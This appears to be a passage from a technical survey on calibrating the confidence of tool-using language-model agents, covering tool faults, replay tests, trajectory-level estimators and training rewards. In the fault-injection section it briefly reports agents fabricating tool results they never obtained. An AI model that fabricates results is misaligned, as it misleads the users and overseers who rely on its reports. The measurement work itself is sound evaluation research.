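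The next table follows one short run. The agent looks up a booking, which, as far as it knows, could be any of 32 equally likely records. It then searches either afternoon or evening flights, with equal probability, through a service that is right 90% of the time. Finally, it changes the booking.

| Step | Action | Observation | Noise in the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | 0 | 5 | 0 |
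| Search for a seat | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Change the booking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The run has 7 bits of entropy, of which less than half a bit is environment noise. Most of the rest comes from reading a booking record, which carries no risk. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a sum of step entropies doesn't estimate the chance of success. Choosing between two equally good flights, for example, adds 1 bit and does no harm.

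### Calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

An operator needs the probability that the whole run succeeds, and multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong answer even when each one is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a run of two steps that must both succeed. A single coin toss decides both steps, so each succeeds half the time, and a confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2 if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

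The error depends on how the step outcomes go together. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of the steps and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Then

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example the second term is $\rho/4$, which gives 1/2 for $\rho=1$ and 0 for $\rho=-1$.

Tool faults often occur together. Suppose the rebooking agent makes five calls to the availability service, each of which works 90% of the time, and needs all five to work. The table gives the chance of that under four fault patterns. In the mixed pattern, the service is down for the whole run in 5% of runs, and in the other runs each call fails independently about 5.3% of the time.

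| How the faults behave | All five calls work | Second call works after the first has |
|---|---|---|
| One outage decides all five | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Half of the faults from outages | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Independent on every call | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Service rejects exactly every tenth request | 0.50 | 0.89 |

A confidence of 0.9 in each call is calibrated in every row. An agent that multiplies these confidences to get 0.59 for the whole run is underconfident by 0.31 if outages cause all the faults, and overconfident by 0.09 if the service rejects every tenth request.

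If $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, the product of the $q_t$ is exactly the probability that all steps succeed. With a single outage, $q_1$ is 0.9 and the other four are 1, so the product is 0.90. An evaluator can estimate these rates from the logs, but the rate for the second call alone isn't enough, because the last two rows of the table differ by only 0.01 in that column and by 0.09 in the outcome. Estimates for late steps rest on few runs, because they exclude runs with an earlier failure. The calculation also assumes that a failed step is final. An agent that searches again after a time-out breaks this assumption, so its step outcomes don't determine whether the run succeeds.

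Lin and colleagues measured how much the steps of a run depend on one another in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an expert planner can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B over 512 runs, multiplying the step success rates gave a 0.49 chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual figure was 0.62. For 50 steps the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. Some of this dependence comes from differences in difficulty between games, which make the steps of a run succeed or fail together. When they compared repeated runs of the same game, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free past was only 0.035, though it rose to 0.395 with a stricter definition of a correct step.

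Overconfident steps instead make the product of the step confidences too high. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions. Its confidence in each answer averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, but only 73% to 79% of the answers were right. Based on the product, 65% to 91% of the chains should have been entirely correct, but only 29% to 42% were. For maths questions answered in one conversation, the product was too high by 0.42. Overconfidence in single answers added 0.47 to the error, and dependence between answers reduced it by 0.05. In these short chains, fixing the step confidences would therefore have helped far more than using a better rule to combine them.

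### How a tool fault turns into a model error

A fault does more damage when later steps build on it. Suppose the flight search service wrongly returns an empty list for direct afternoon flights. The agent tells the passenger that no direct seat is left and writes in its notes that the route has no direct flights today, although the list covered only the afternoon. When the passenger asks about the evening, the agent answers from its notes without searching. It then correctly finds a flight with a stopover, checks the connection time and changes the booking. The grader records a failure because a direct seat was free.

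The log of this run contains one tool fault and one model error that would not have happened without it. The model's confidence probably stays high, since every later step is consistent with the conversation. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for agents that misread a screen. Once the misreading is in the history, an agent's confidence in its later reasoning can be well calibrated even though that reasoning starts from a false premise.

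Their ALFWorld runs show how hard it is to recover from an early error, although the models themselves made the errors there. In runs with an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in the action that caused it. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to the distance from the goal it had before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error, which count against a limit of 50. Another possible reason is that runs with an early error were harder from the start.

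### Swapping in the correct observation

Replaying the run from the faulty step, as in the resume test for unclear failures, can separate the harm a fault does from the difficulty of the task. One group of continuations receives the correct observation $o_t^*$ at step $t$ and a control group receives the faulty $o_t$. The effect of the fault is the difference in final success:

$$\Delta_t=\Pr(Y=1\mid h_{t-1},a_t,o_t^*)-\Pr(Y=1\mid h_{t-1},a_t,o_t).$$

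Everything after step $t$ has to run again, because the old messages respond to the wrong observation. The service should work normally for the rest of the runs in both groups, so that the swapped reply is the only difference between them.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 32 of 40 continuations with the true seat list and in 8 of 40 with the false empty one. The false list lowered the chance of success by 0.60, give or take 0.18. The agent still fails in 20% of continuations with the true list, and those failures are due to the model if nothing else in the environment went wrong.

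In a third group of continuations, the agent gets the false list at step $t$ and the true one only after the passenger has accepted a stopover. This group can show how quickly the fault does its damage. If 16 of 40 continuations then succeed, the late correction recovers a third of the drop in success rate that the fault caused. Lin and colleagues use the term intervention advantage for the expected gain from acting now compared with letting the run continue. They point out that two runs can have the same risk of failure while only one can still be saved.

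Correcting one reply at a time can miss the cause of a failure when a run has several faults. For example, a passenger may need both an outward and a return flight, and the service may wrongly return an empty list for each. Correcting either reply alone would leave the success rate at 0, so each fault would seem harmless, but correcting both might raise it to 0.8. The evaluator should therefore correct all known faults together first, and test them separately only if the success rate changes.

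The main drawback is the number of continuations needed. Detecting a difference between success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 takes about 36 continuations in each group, by the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates. If the fault lies halfway through the run, those 72 half-length continuations take as much compute as 36 full runs, all to explain a single failure. If nobody knows which of ten replies was false, testing every one could take as much compute as 360 full runs. Checking the replies against a reference copy first takes far less. To measure the average effect of a fault across many runs, one pair of continuations from each of about 36 affected runs is enough, provided that the outcomes within a pair aren't negatively correlated.

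The method also needs a correct observation to insert. A seat search has one, but an open web search has no single correct reply, so the evaluator can only compare how well the agent does when given different plausible results.

### Scores for a whole run

Replay is too slow for a live system, so researchers have built estimators that turn one run, or a few, into a single score. The simplest adds up the uncertainty of the steps. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), as Lin and colleagues describe it, improves on this by giving each step a weight:

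$$\hat U=\sum_{t} w_t\,u_t .$$

The input $u_t$ is any measure of the agent's uncertainty at step $t$. A learned function computes the weight $w_t$ from the current situation and the history, so doubt about which flight to book can count for more than doubt about how to phrase a greeting. But the output is a single risk score that combines the effects of the environment and the model. A time-out affects the score only if it makes the agent's next step less certain or changes that step's weight.

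UProp, also in the account of Lin and colleagues, aims at epistemic uncertainty alone. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the model is uncertain about. The method adds up how much each action reveals about it:

$$\hat U_{\text{UProp}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta;a_t\mid h_{t-1}).$$

It estimates each term by sampling alternative decision paths and comparing their distributions of actions. The sum of these terms needs the same careful interpretation as the sum of action entropies, because $h_{t-1}$ contains observations and the sum therefore reflects what actions and observations together reveal. If $\theta$ stands for candidate versions of the model, the observations add no information about $\theta$ beyond the actions that led to them, so the sum equals the information about $\theta$ in the whole trajectory.

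Of these estimators, UProp comes closest to separating model uncertainty from environment noise, because in principle it leaves out noise in the replies. In practice, this requires the sampled paths to meet the same environment. If one path reaches the service during an outage and another reaches it afterwards, their actions will differ for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The evaluator can avoid this by giving every path the same recorded history before comparing the next action. Like repeated runs, UProp misses the model's consistent mistakes. Lin and colleagues left both SAUP and UProp out of their experiments because they need more than an ordinary log. UProp needs several sampled paths, and SAUP needs trained weights.

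#### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* calls its predictor Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC. The only input is the log-probability of every token the agent wrote. From these it computes 48 features in four groups:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its values in the first and last steps
- the number and length of the steps

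A logistic regression $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b)$ turns the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of success. In the reduced version, a penalty on the weights $\mathbf{w}$ sets many of them to zero.

The tests covered eight benchmarks of factual questions, reasoning problems and general assistant tasks. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step after temperature scaling. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard expert questions.

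| Benchmark | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step, scaled | HTC, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| SimpleQA | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| GPQA | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| HLE | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The scaled last step is the fairer comparison because, like HTC, it has learned from recorded outcomes. HTC ranks runs clearly better than this baseline on SimpleQA and GPQA, but its calibration on SimpleQA is practically the same. On HLE, HTC has a much lower ECE but nearly the same AUROC, so it mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds there, not which runs succeed. A language model supplied the success labels and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample, so the labels' error rate could exceed some of the ECE values in the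 table.

HTC combines the effects of environment and model in one score. It takes no observations as input, so a tool fault affects the score only by changing the agent's wording or the number of steps. Because HTC is trained on recorded outcomes, it predicts as-deployed success in the environment that produced its training runs. It can be poorly calibrated on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. A predictor trained on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, against 0.031 for one trained on HLE itself. Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On GAIA, which was not among the seven, the combined predictor had an ECE of 0.118, against 0.142 for one trained on GAIA directly. Its AUROC was lower, however, at 0.647 against 0.686. None of these tests varied the reliability of a tool.

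#### TRACER

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the idea that a few bad moments decide whether a conversation with tools and a user fails. Averaging over all steps hides such moments. Their score uses four signals:

- **Surprisal** $U_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that carry content, leaving out stop words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
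- **Repetition** $D_{\text{rep}}(t)$ compares the agent's message with its recent ones. It multiplies similarity of meaning by overlap of words, so a list of different flights scores lower than a real loop.
- **Tool mismatch** $D^{A}_o(t)$ is the distance in meaning between a tool call and the reply.
- **User mismatch** $D^{U}_o(t)$ is the same distance between the agent's message and the user's answer.

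The risk of a step is the largest signal after weighting, and the score for the run combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single worst one:

$$r_t=\max\{U_t,\;\alpha D_{\text{rep}}(t),\;\beta D^{A}_o(t),\;\gamma D^{U}_o(t)\},\qquad \text{TRACER}=(1-w)\,\mathrm{TM}_k+w\max_t r_t .$$

Here $\mathrm{TM}_k$ is the mean risk of the riskiest fraction $k$ of the steps. Suppose five steps have risks of 0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. With $k=0.4$ and $w=0.5$, the two riskiest steps average 0.7, and the score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80. The plain average of all five risks is 0.48.

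On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, Tayebati and colleagues report improvements over earlier scores of up to 37.1% in AUROC and up to 55% in AUARC, a measure of how well a score picks out the runs to decline. If the 37.1% is a relative gain, it would raise an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.69.

TRACER also splits risk between agent and user, but this doesn't separate the model from its environment, because it assigns each step to whoever acted. A mismatch between a search and the service's faulty reply therefore counts towards the agent. An agent that repeats a search after a time-out also gets a high repetition score, even if retrying was right. The surprisal term has a similar limit. Its expected value is the entropy of the true word distribution plus a penalty for the model's mismatch with it. Tayebati and colleagues interpret these as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the score contains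 only their sum. When the score covers the agent's own words, sampled at a temperature of 1, the true distribution is the model's own and the mismatch is zero.

The score provably bounds the probability of failure, assuming that the risk of a step is always at least proportional to its chance of causing a failure. A false empty list can violate this assumption because its text is identical to that of a correct empty list, so both get the same mismatch score. Any score that uses only the transcript has this limit. Until something later in the conversation contradicts a false reply, such a score can at best reflect how often replies of that type are wrong.

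#### Models with a place for the environment

The review by Lin and colleagues describes two other approaches that could separate the causes. One is a Bayesian network for agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. It links observable signals, such as disagreement between samples, to hidden variables for whether each stage was correct, and estimates the probability that a given stage was at fault. Adding a variable for the tool would give a separate probability that the environment was at fault, though estimating it would require labelled tool faults.

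The other treats the run as a Markov chain, in which the agent moves between a few states until it succeeds or fails. With $Q$ for the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and $\mathbf{b}$ for those of succeeding directly from each, the chance of eventual success from every state is

$$\mathbf{r}=(I-Q)^{-1}\mathbf{b}.$$

Suppose the availability service answers 80% of searches and the rest time out. After a time-out, the agent searches again 75% of the time and otherwise gives up. Once it has a list, it books correctly 90% of the time. The chance of success is 0.9 from the booking state and 0.8 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.75), or about 0.85, from the search state. Setting the time-out rate to zero raises the latter to 0.90, which is working-environment success, so one model supplies both targets. These results depend on the chosen states. During an outage, a second search is more likely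 to fail than the first, and the chain accounts for this only if it has an extra state for a service that is down.

### Calibration at checkpoints

An estimator that runs alongside the agent produces a confidence at every step, and each of these can be right or wrong. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Let $c_{jt}$ be the confidence that run $j$ will succeed, given at step $t$, and $Y_j$ the final outcome. The measure collects the pairs from all $n$ checkpoints, sorts them into bins $B_m$ by confidence, and averages the absolute gaps as the ordinary ECE does:

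$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in B_m}\big(Y_j-c_{jt}\big)\right| .$$

Individual steps don't need their own labels, because every checkpoint uses the outcome of its run as its label. The choice of checkpoints must not depend on the agent's confidence. If the deployed agent has a rule that stops a run when confidence is low, the evaluator has to turn that rule off during the test.

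Lin and colleagues computed the measure for Qwen2.5-32B on the 300 multi-article questions mentioned earlier, which come from a set called HotpotQA. At each step the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Over 954 checkpoints the TC-ECE was 0.125, which doesn't look alarming. The table breaks the result down by step. (Lin and colleagues report gaps with the opposite sign.)

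| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Gap | +0.166 | +0.025 | −0.163 | −0.278 | −0.283 | −0.320 |
| Gap after recalibration | +0.072 | +0.027 | −0.014 | −0.263 | −0.316 | −0.414 |

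The agent starts out underconfident and ends up overconfident. The gaps average only −0.013 when weighted by the number of runs, because the early and late errors cancel. Recalibrating all checkpoints together lowered the TC-ECE to an excellent 0.028 but made the gaps at steps 5 and 6 worse. An operator who relied on the pooled figure would overtrust the agent most in the long, troubled runs where a warning matters.

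Late overconfidence appeared in all four configurations, while the early gap varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, but it was overconfident at every step, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. In ALFWorld, the gap went from +0.12 over the first ten steps to −0.42 over the last ten for Qwen3.5-9B, and from −0.30 to −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were underconfident about their individual steps throughout. One signal can therefore be too low while the other is too high in the same run, so the two should be checked separately.

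Computing a separate ECE for each step doesn't reliably reveal the drift, because ECE comes out too high in small groups. For the HotpotQA agent, the largest ECE at any step was 2.3 times the pooled value, but when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecast with the same numbers of runs, the typical ratio was 2.2. The signed gap doesn't have this problem, and it also shows the direction of the error.

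Much of the drift comes from which runs are still going. Easy runs finish early, so the success rate among the remaining runs falls, and the agent's confidence has to fall too if it is to stay calibrated. The current step number is therefore a useful predictor, and any monitor has access to it. A monitor can't know the final length of a run in progress, but a test on finished runs can inadvertently include that information. In the HotpotQA runs, adding the final length to a baseline that used only the step number raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. A score like HTC, which counts the steps of a completed run, should be compared with a baseline that also uses the final length.

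Tool faults can produce the same drift, because retries make runs longer. Suppose the rebooking agent states 0.9 at every step of 100 runs. In 80 of them the service works, the run takes five steps, and 72 succeed. In the other 20 there is an outage, and the agent repeats its search until it reaches the ten-step limit and fails. The as-deployed gap is −0.18 at step 1 and −0.90 from step 6 onwards, when only the outage runs remain. The TC-ECE is 0.30, because each outage run contributes twice as many checkpoints as each of the others. A variant that weights every run equally, which Lin and colleagues also report, gives 0.18.

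If outages strike at random, 90% of the 20 runs would have succeeded with a working service, so the gap measured against working-environment success is 0 at every step. The apparent late overconfidence about the model's own ability then comes entirely from the outages. However, after five time-outs in a row, 0.9 is a bad forecast of what the live system will record, and the agent had the evidence to lower it.

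## Testing what the agent's confidence responds to

An agent that states 0.9 confidence after five tool time-outs has ignored them, but a single calibration score doesn't show whether an agent's confidence depends on how reliable its tools are. An evaluator can test this by running the same tasks several times and changing only the tools' reliability.

### The fault-rate test

The evaluator runs the agent at fault rates of 0%, 10% and 30% and records its confidence and success at each. Suppose a fault disables the availability service for the whole run, and the rebooking agent succeeds on 85% of runs where the service works and on none of the others. Its overall success rate falls from 0.85 to about 0.77 and 0.60 as the fault rate rises, while its success rate on runs where the service works stays at 0.85.

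An agent that always states 0.85 confidence is therefore calibrated when the environment works, but overconfident in deployment, by 0.25 at the highest fault rate. The table compares it with four other agents that have the same success rates.

| Average confidence at 0%, 10%, 30% faults | As-deployed gap at 30% | Working-environment gap at 30% | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | −0.25 | 0 | The agent ignores the faults or can't see them |
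| 0.85, 0.77, 0.60 | 0 | +0.25 | The agent allows for the faults |
| 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.55 | The agent overreacts |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.10 | The agent mistakes extra text, such as retries, for evidence |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.10 | The agent is overconfident even when the tools work |

The last two agents have identical gaps at a 30% fault rate and can be distinguished only at lower fault rates. Flat confidence is harmless if the agent recovers well. For example, if faults occur independently in each search and the agent may search three times, its success rate at a 30% fault rate is 0.83, so an agent that states 0.85 is nearly calibrated for both targets.

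An agent's average confidence may not show how it allows for faults. At the 30% fault rate, one agent might state 0.60 confidence on every run, while another might state 0.85 when the service worked and 0 when it failed. Both are calibrated as deployed, but the first has an AUROC of 0.50 and the second 0.87. The evaluator should therefore compare confidence in runs that hit a fault with confidence in runs that didn't.

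The point at which the agent states its confidence also matters. Before its first call, an agent has no information about the fault rate unless it was told the rate or learned it in training, so its confidence at that point needn't vary with the rate. Confidence at the end of the run should reflect any time-outs the agent has seen.

Silent faults are harder to test because the agent may see no sign of them. Suppose 20% of routes are full, and a fault makes the service return an empty list for a route with free seats. After an empty list, the probability that the route is full is 1 at a fault rate of 0%, 0.71 at 10% and 0.45 at 30%. An agent that doesn't know the fault rate can't work out which probability applies. But if a later call shows a free seat, the agent has evidence that the list was wrong, so the evaluator should also record what the agent had seen when it gave its confidence.

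The evaluator needs to define what the fault rate applies to. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies it to each tool step, so longer tasks have more faults. At 10% per call, a run with five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault, and at 30% the chance is 83%. The study generates faults from a seed that depends partly on the fault rate, so a call that fails at 10% may succeed at 30%. A better method for a calibration test is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each call, reuse it in all three conditions, and inject a fault whenever it is below the fault rate. Every fault at 10% then also occurs at 30%.

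The 30% condition is useful because its effect is easy to detect. Under the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates, distinguishing 0.85 from 0.60 takes about 45 runs per condition, while distinguishing 0.85 from 0.77 takes about 334. With paired runs, about 85 pairs are enough for the smaller difference.

### What fault-injection studies have measured

*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected tool calls at random at the same three rates. Performance fell noticeably at 10% for every task length and difficulty, and fell further at 30%. But a fall in performance alone doesn't show whether the agent ignores faults or allows for them. According to the overview in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), other benchmarks that inject tool failures also measure robustness.

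*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) evaluated 15 models on robustness and calibration, but as separate metrics. Fault robustness is success with injected faults divided by success without them, capped at 1. The calibration score is 1 minus the ECE, and its definition doesn't require a second set of runs with faults. At the 30% rate, the first two agents in the table would both have a fault robustness of 0.70, and they would also have the same calibration score if it came from the fault-free runs. Asking for confidence in the fault runs as well would distinguish them with almost no extra work.

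The type of fault can matter more than how often it occurs. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes tool responses before they reach the agent. Two agents built on a Gemini model each passed all 40 tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 19 of 40 in which the data were bad. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested nine fault types on 30 tasks and found that how agents failed depended more on the fault type than on the model. Some agents reported a specific result they had never obtained. The results of a fault-rate test that mixes visible and silent faults would therefore depend on the mixture, so the evaluator should run the test separately for each kind.

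Agents often trust a wrong tool result over their own correct answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measured how often agents used corrupted tool results in their final answers. With the subtler of two kinds of corruption, they did so in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for a sub-agent (another agent that does part of the work) and 35.5% for code execution. On questions that the models answered correctly without a tool, corrupted search results replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time.

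*ToolGate* (2026) measured an agent's belief directly, as the probability that an object was present in an image. When a tool correctly confirmed the object, the average belief was 0.993. When the tool falsely claimed that the object was absent, the belief fell to 0.142, or to 0.461 if the prompt told the agent to be sceptical. If an agent is 99% sure of what it sees and knows that its tool is right 90% of the time, one contradictory result should lower its belief only to about 92%. The agent in the experiment thus treated the tool as far more than 90% reliable.

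Agents can also be too sceptical of valid tool results. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted at most one tool result per run on 31 mathematics problems and also measured how often agents wrongly flagged valid results. The study excluded 27 of the 248 runs assigned a corrupted result because the agent never called the affected tool. That makes sense when measuring how agents react to a corrupted result, but a fault-rate test should include such runs, because avoiding an unreliable tool also affects as-deployed success.

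The experiment closest to the fault-rate test uses retrieved text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave language models questions and a passage containing the answer, then added two noisy passages that were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory. The table summarises the results for two models with 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions.

| Two added passages | Average confidence | AUROC |
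|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | Fell by 8.6% and 15.7% |
| Related but unhelpful | Rose | Fell by 4.6% and 10.7% |
| Contradictory | About the same | Fell by 9.1% and 16.1% |

Contradictory passages also raised the calibration error most, by 31.6% and 35.1%. The models thus became more confident when they received text that didn't help, and failed to become less confident when the evidence conflicted. But adding this noise also tripled the number of passages. Without a control that adds two helpful passages, it isn't clear how much of the rise came from having more to read.

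Liu and colleagues also propose that irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence, and that a model given contradictory passages should fall back on its own knowledge. The first rule also suits tools, but the second doesn't help the rebooking agent, because a model's own knowledge doesn't include which seats are free today. If two searches return conflicting results, the agent should search again or lower its confidence.

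### Web search and code execution

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues compared two types of tool. They call web search an evidence tool because it returns open-ended information, and code execution a verification tool because it gives definite feedback. Their first study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three settings: without tools, with a tool the prompt told it to use, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

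The measure was the mean confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so the questions are the same across each row. Natural Questions and HotpotQA consist of factual questions, and the other sets contain mathematics problems.

| Data set | Tool | Confidence on wrong answers: no tool, prompted, trained | Success: no tool, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879, 0.901, 0.948 | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% |
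| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859, 0.911, 0.967 | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968, 0.915, 0.868 | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968, 0.904, 0.879 | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971, 0.913, 0.890 | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% |

In every data set, confidence on wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between the model without tools and the trained model are statistically significant. They attribute the rise to noise in the retrieved information. They add that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and that the agent may treat searching as proof of diligence.

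The figures leave out the questions the model got right, so they don't show that search made calibration worse overall. On Natural Questions, search raised confidence on wrong answers by 0.07 but raised success by almost 28 percentage points. If the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its calibration gap would have shrunk from −0.72 to −0.52 on Natural Questions and barely changed on HotpotQA, from −0.67 to −0.69.

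The study also can't show that noise caused the rise. It compared search on factual questions with code on mathematics, so the tool and the task changed together. Without tools, the model's confidence on wrong answers was about 0.97 in mathematics and 0.86 to 0.88 on the factual questions, so code had almost no room to raise it and search had more. The study didn't vary the amount of noise in either tool.

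The noise in the first study may have been irrelevant or misleading text rather than environment noise. The trained search agent's success rates match those in the main experiments, where the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. If the first study used the same setup, the same query should have returned the same passages each time, so repeating the call couldn't reveal the noise.

The results of Liu and colleagues partly support the explanation. Irrelevant passages raised confidence on the same questions, but contradictory passages didn't, and the number of passages could account for some of the effect. The contrast between the tools may also depend on whether errors are visible. Code execution gives useful feedback when it fails with an error message, but in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents adopted silently corrupted code results in more than a third of cases.

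A better test would keep the questions, the tool and the number of passages fixed, and replace 0%, 10% and 30% of the passages with irrelevant ones. If confidence on wrong answers rises with the share of irrelevant passages, noise is the likely cause. For code, the evaluator could inject the same number of faults in two conditions, as error messages in one and as wrong values in the other. If only the error messages lower confidence, whether the agent can see the fault matters more than the type of tool.

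### What training on outcomes teaches

Reinforcement learning can also reward the confidence itself. Hathidara uses the Brier reward $1-(c-Y)^2$ at each step, where $Y$ is the final outcome of the run. Let $p$ be the probability of success given what the agent has seen so far. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(c-Y)^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=p$. But $p$ is the probability that the training environment will record a success, so it includes that environment's tool faults and grading errors.

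Suppose the rebooking agent trains with a service that fails on 10% of runs. Before its first search, it should learn to state a confidence of about 0.77. That would make it underconfident by 0.08 in an environment without faults and overconfident by 0.17 in one with faults on 30% of runs. What it learns about time-outs is also specific to the training environment, so an agent trained on independent faults would stay far too confident during a lasting outage.

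An evaluator who wants the agent's confidence to reflect its chance of success when the environment works properly can switch the faults off during training, or correct the recorded outcomes before training on them. If the confidence should instead reflect the chance of success in deployment, the training environment needs the same kinds of fault as the live one, at similar rates.

#### Rewards for calibrated answers

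Xuan and colleagues tested two types of reward for search agents, including the Brier-based reward $R=Z-\lambda(q-Z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\lambda=1$, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is zero, so the reward can encourage a model to give up. The 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its success rate also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

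Their own reward guarantees that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at

$$q=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}.$$

This equals $p$ only if $\beta_1=\beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, the reward would train the model to state 67% confidence when its chance of being right is 50%.

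With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's success on Natural Questions rose slightly to 45.5%, and its calibration error fell to 0.303. The error fell most, by 68%, on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions the model hadn't trained on, where it went from 0.610 to 0.192. AUROC on that set rose from 0.702 to 0.763, so the training also improved the ranking of answers. The comparison with simple recalibration was a weaker test than it could have been, because Xuan and colleagues set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data. Calibration on mathematics also improved, but the error remained high on the hard AIME problems, even though the model received feedback from running code.

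A test of transfer to a noisier setting replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with Serper, a commercial web-search service. The trained agents were again better calibrated than the ordinary search agents, but the new setting was easier. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on SimpleQA-verified was 76%, about twice its rate with the Wikipedia copy.

An overconfident agent looks better calibrated when its success rate rises, even if its confidence doesn't change. With the Wikipedia copy, the ordinary agent had a success rate of 0.348 and an ECE of 0.610, so its average confidence was at most 0.96. Had it also stated 0.96 with Serper, its overconfidence would have shrunk from 0.61 to 0.20. The agent trained for calibration had an average confidence of at most 0.56 with the Wikipedia copy, so the same confidence with Serper would have left it underconfident by at least 0.20. Its reported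 advantage therefore suggests that its confidence rose as results improved. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that confidence would fall if the service became less reliable.

#### Confidence in the final outcome of a run

In Hathidara's experiments, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and most of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the success rate of 0.057 over all steps.

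He then measured separately whether confidence distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, and whether it distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same task. In the simulated household, training raised the AUROC for telling easy tasks from hard ones already at the first step, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

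This second comparison, within tasks, is more relevant to tool faults. An outage often affects one attempt at a task but not the next, so an agent that responds to outages should state lower confidence in the affected attempt. An agent can learn which tasks are hard without doing this. In text adventure games, training improved the within-task result during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. That was a separate training run in a second environment, and neither experiment tested a trained agent with less reliable tools.

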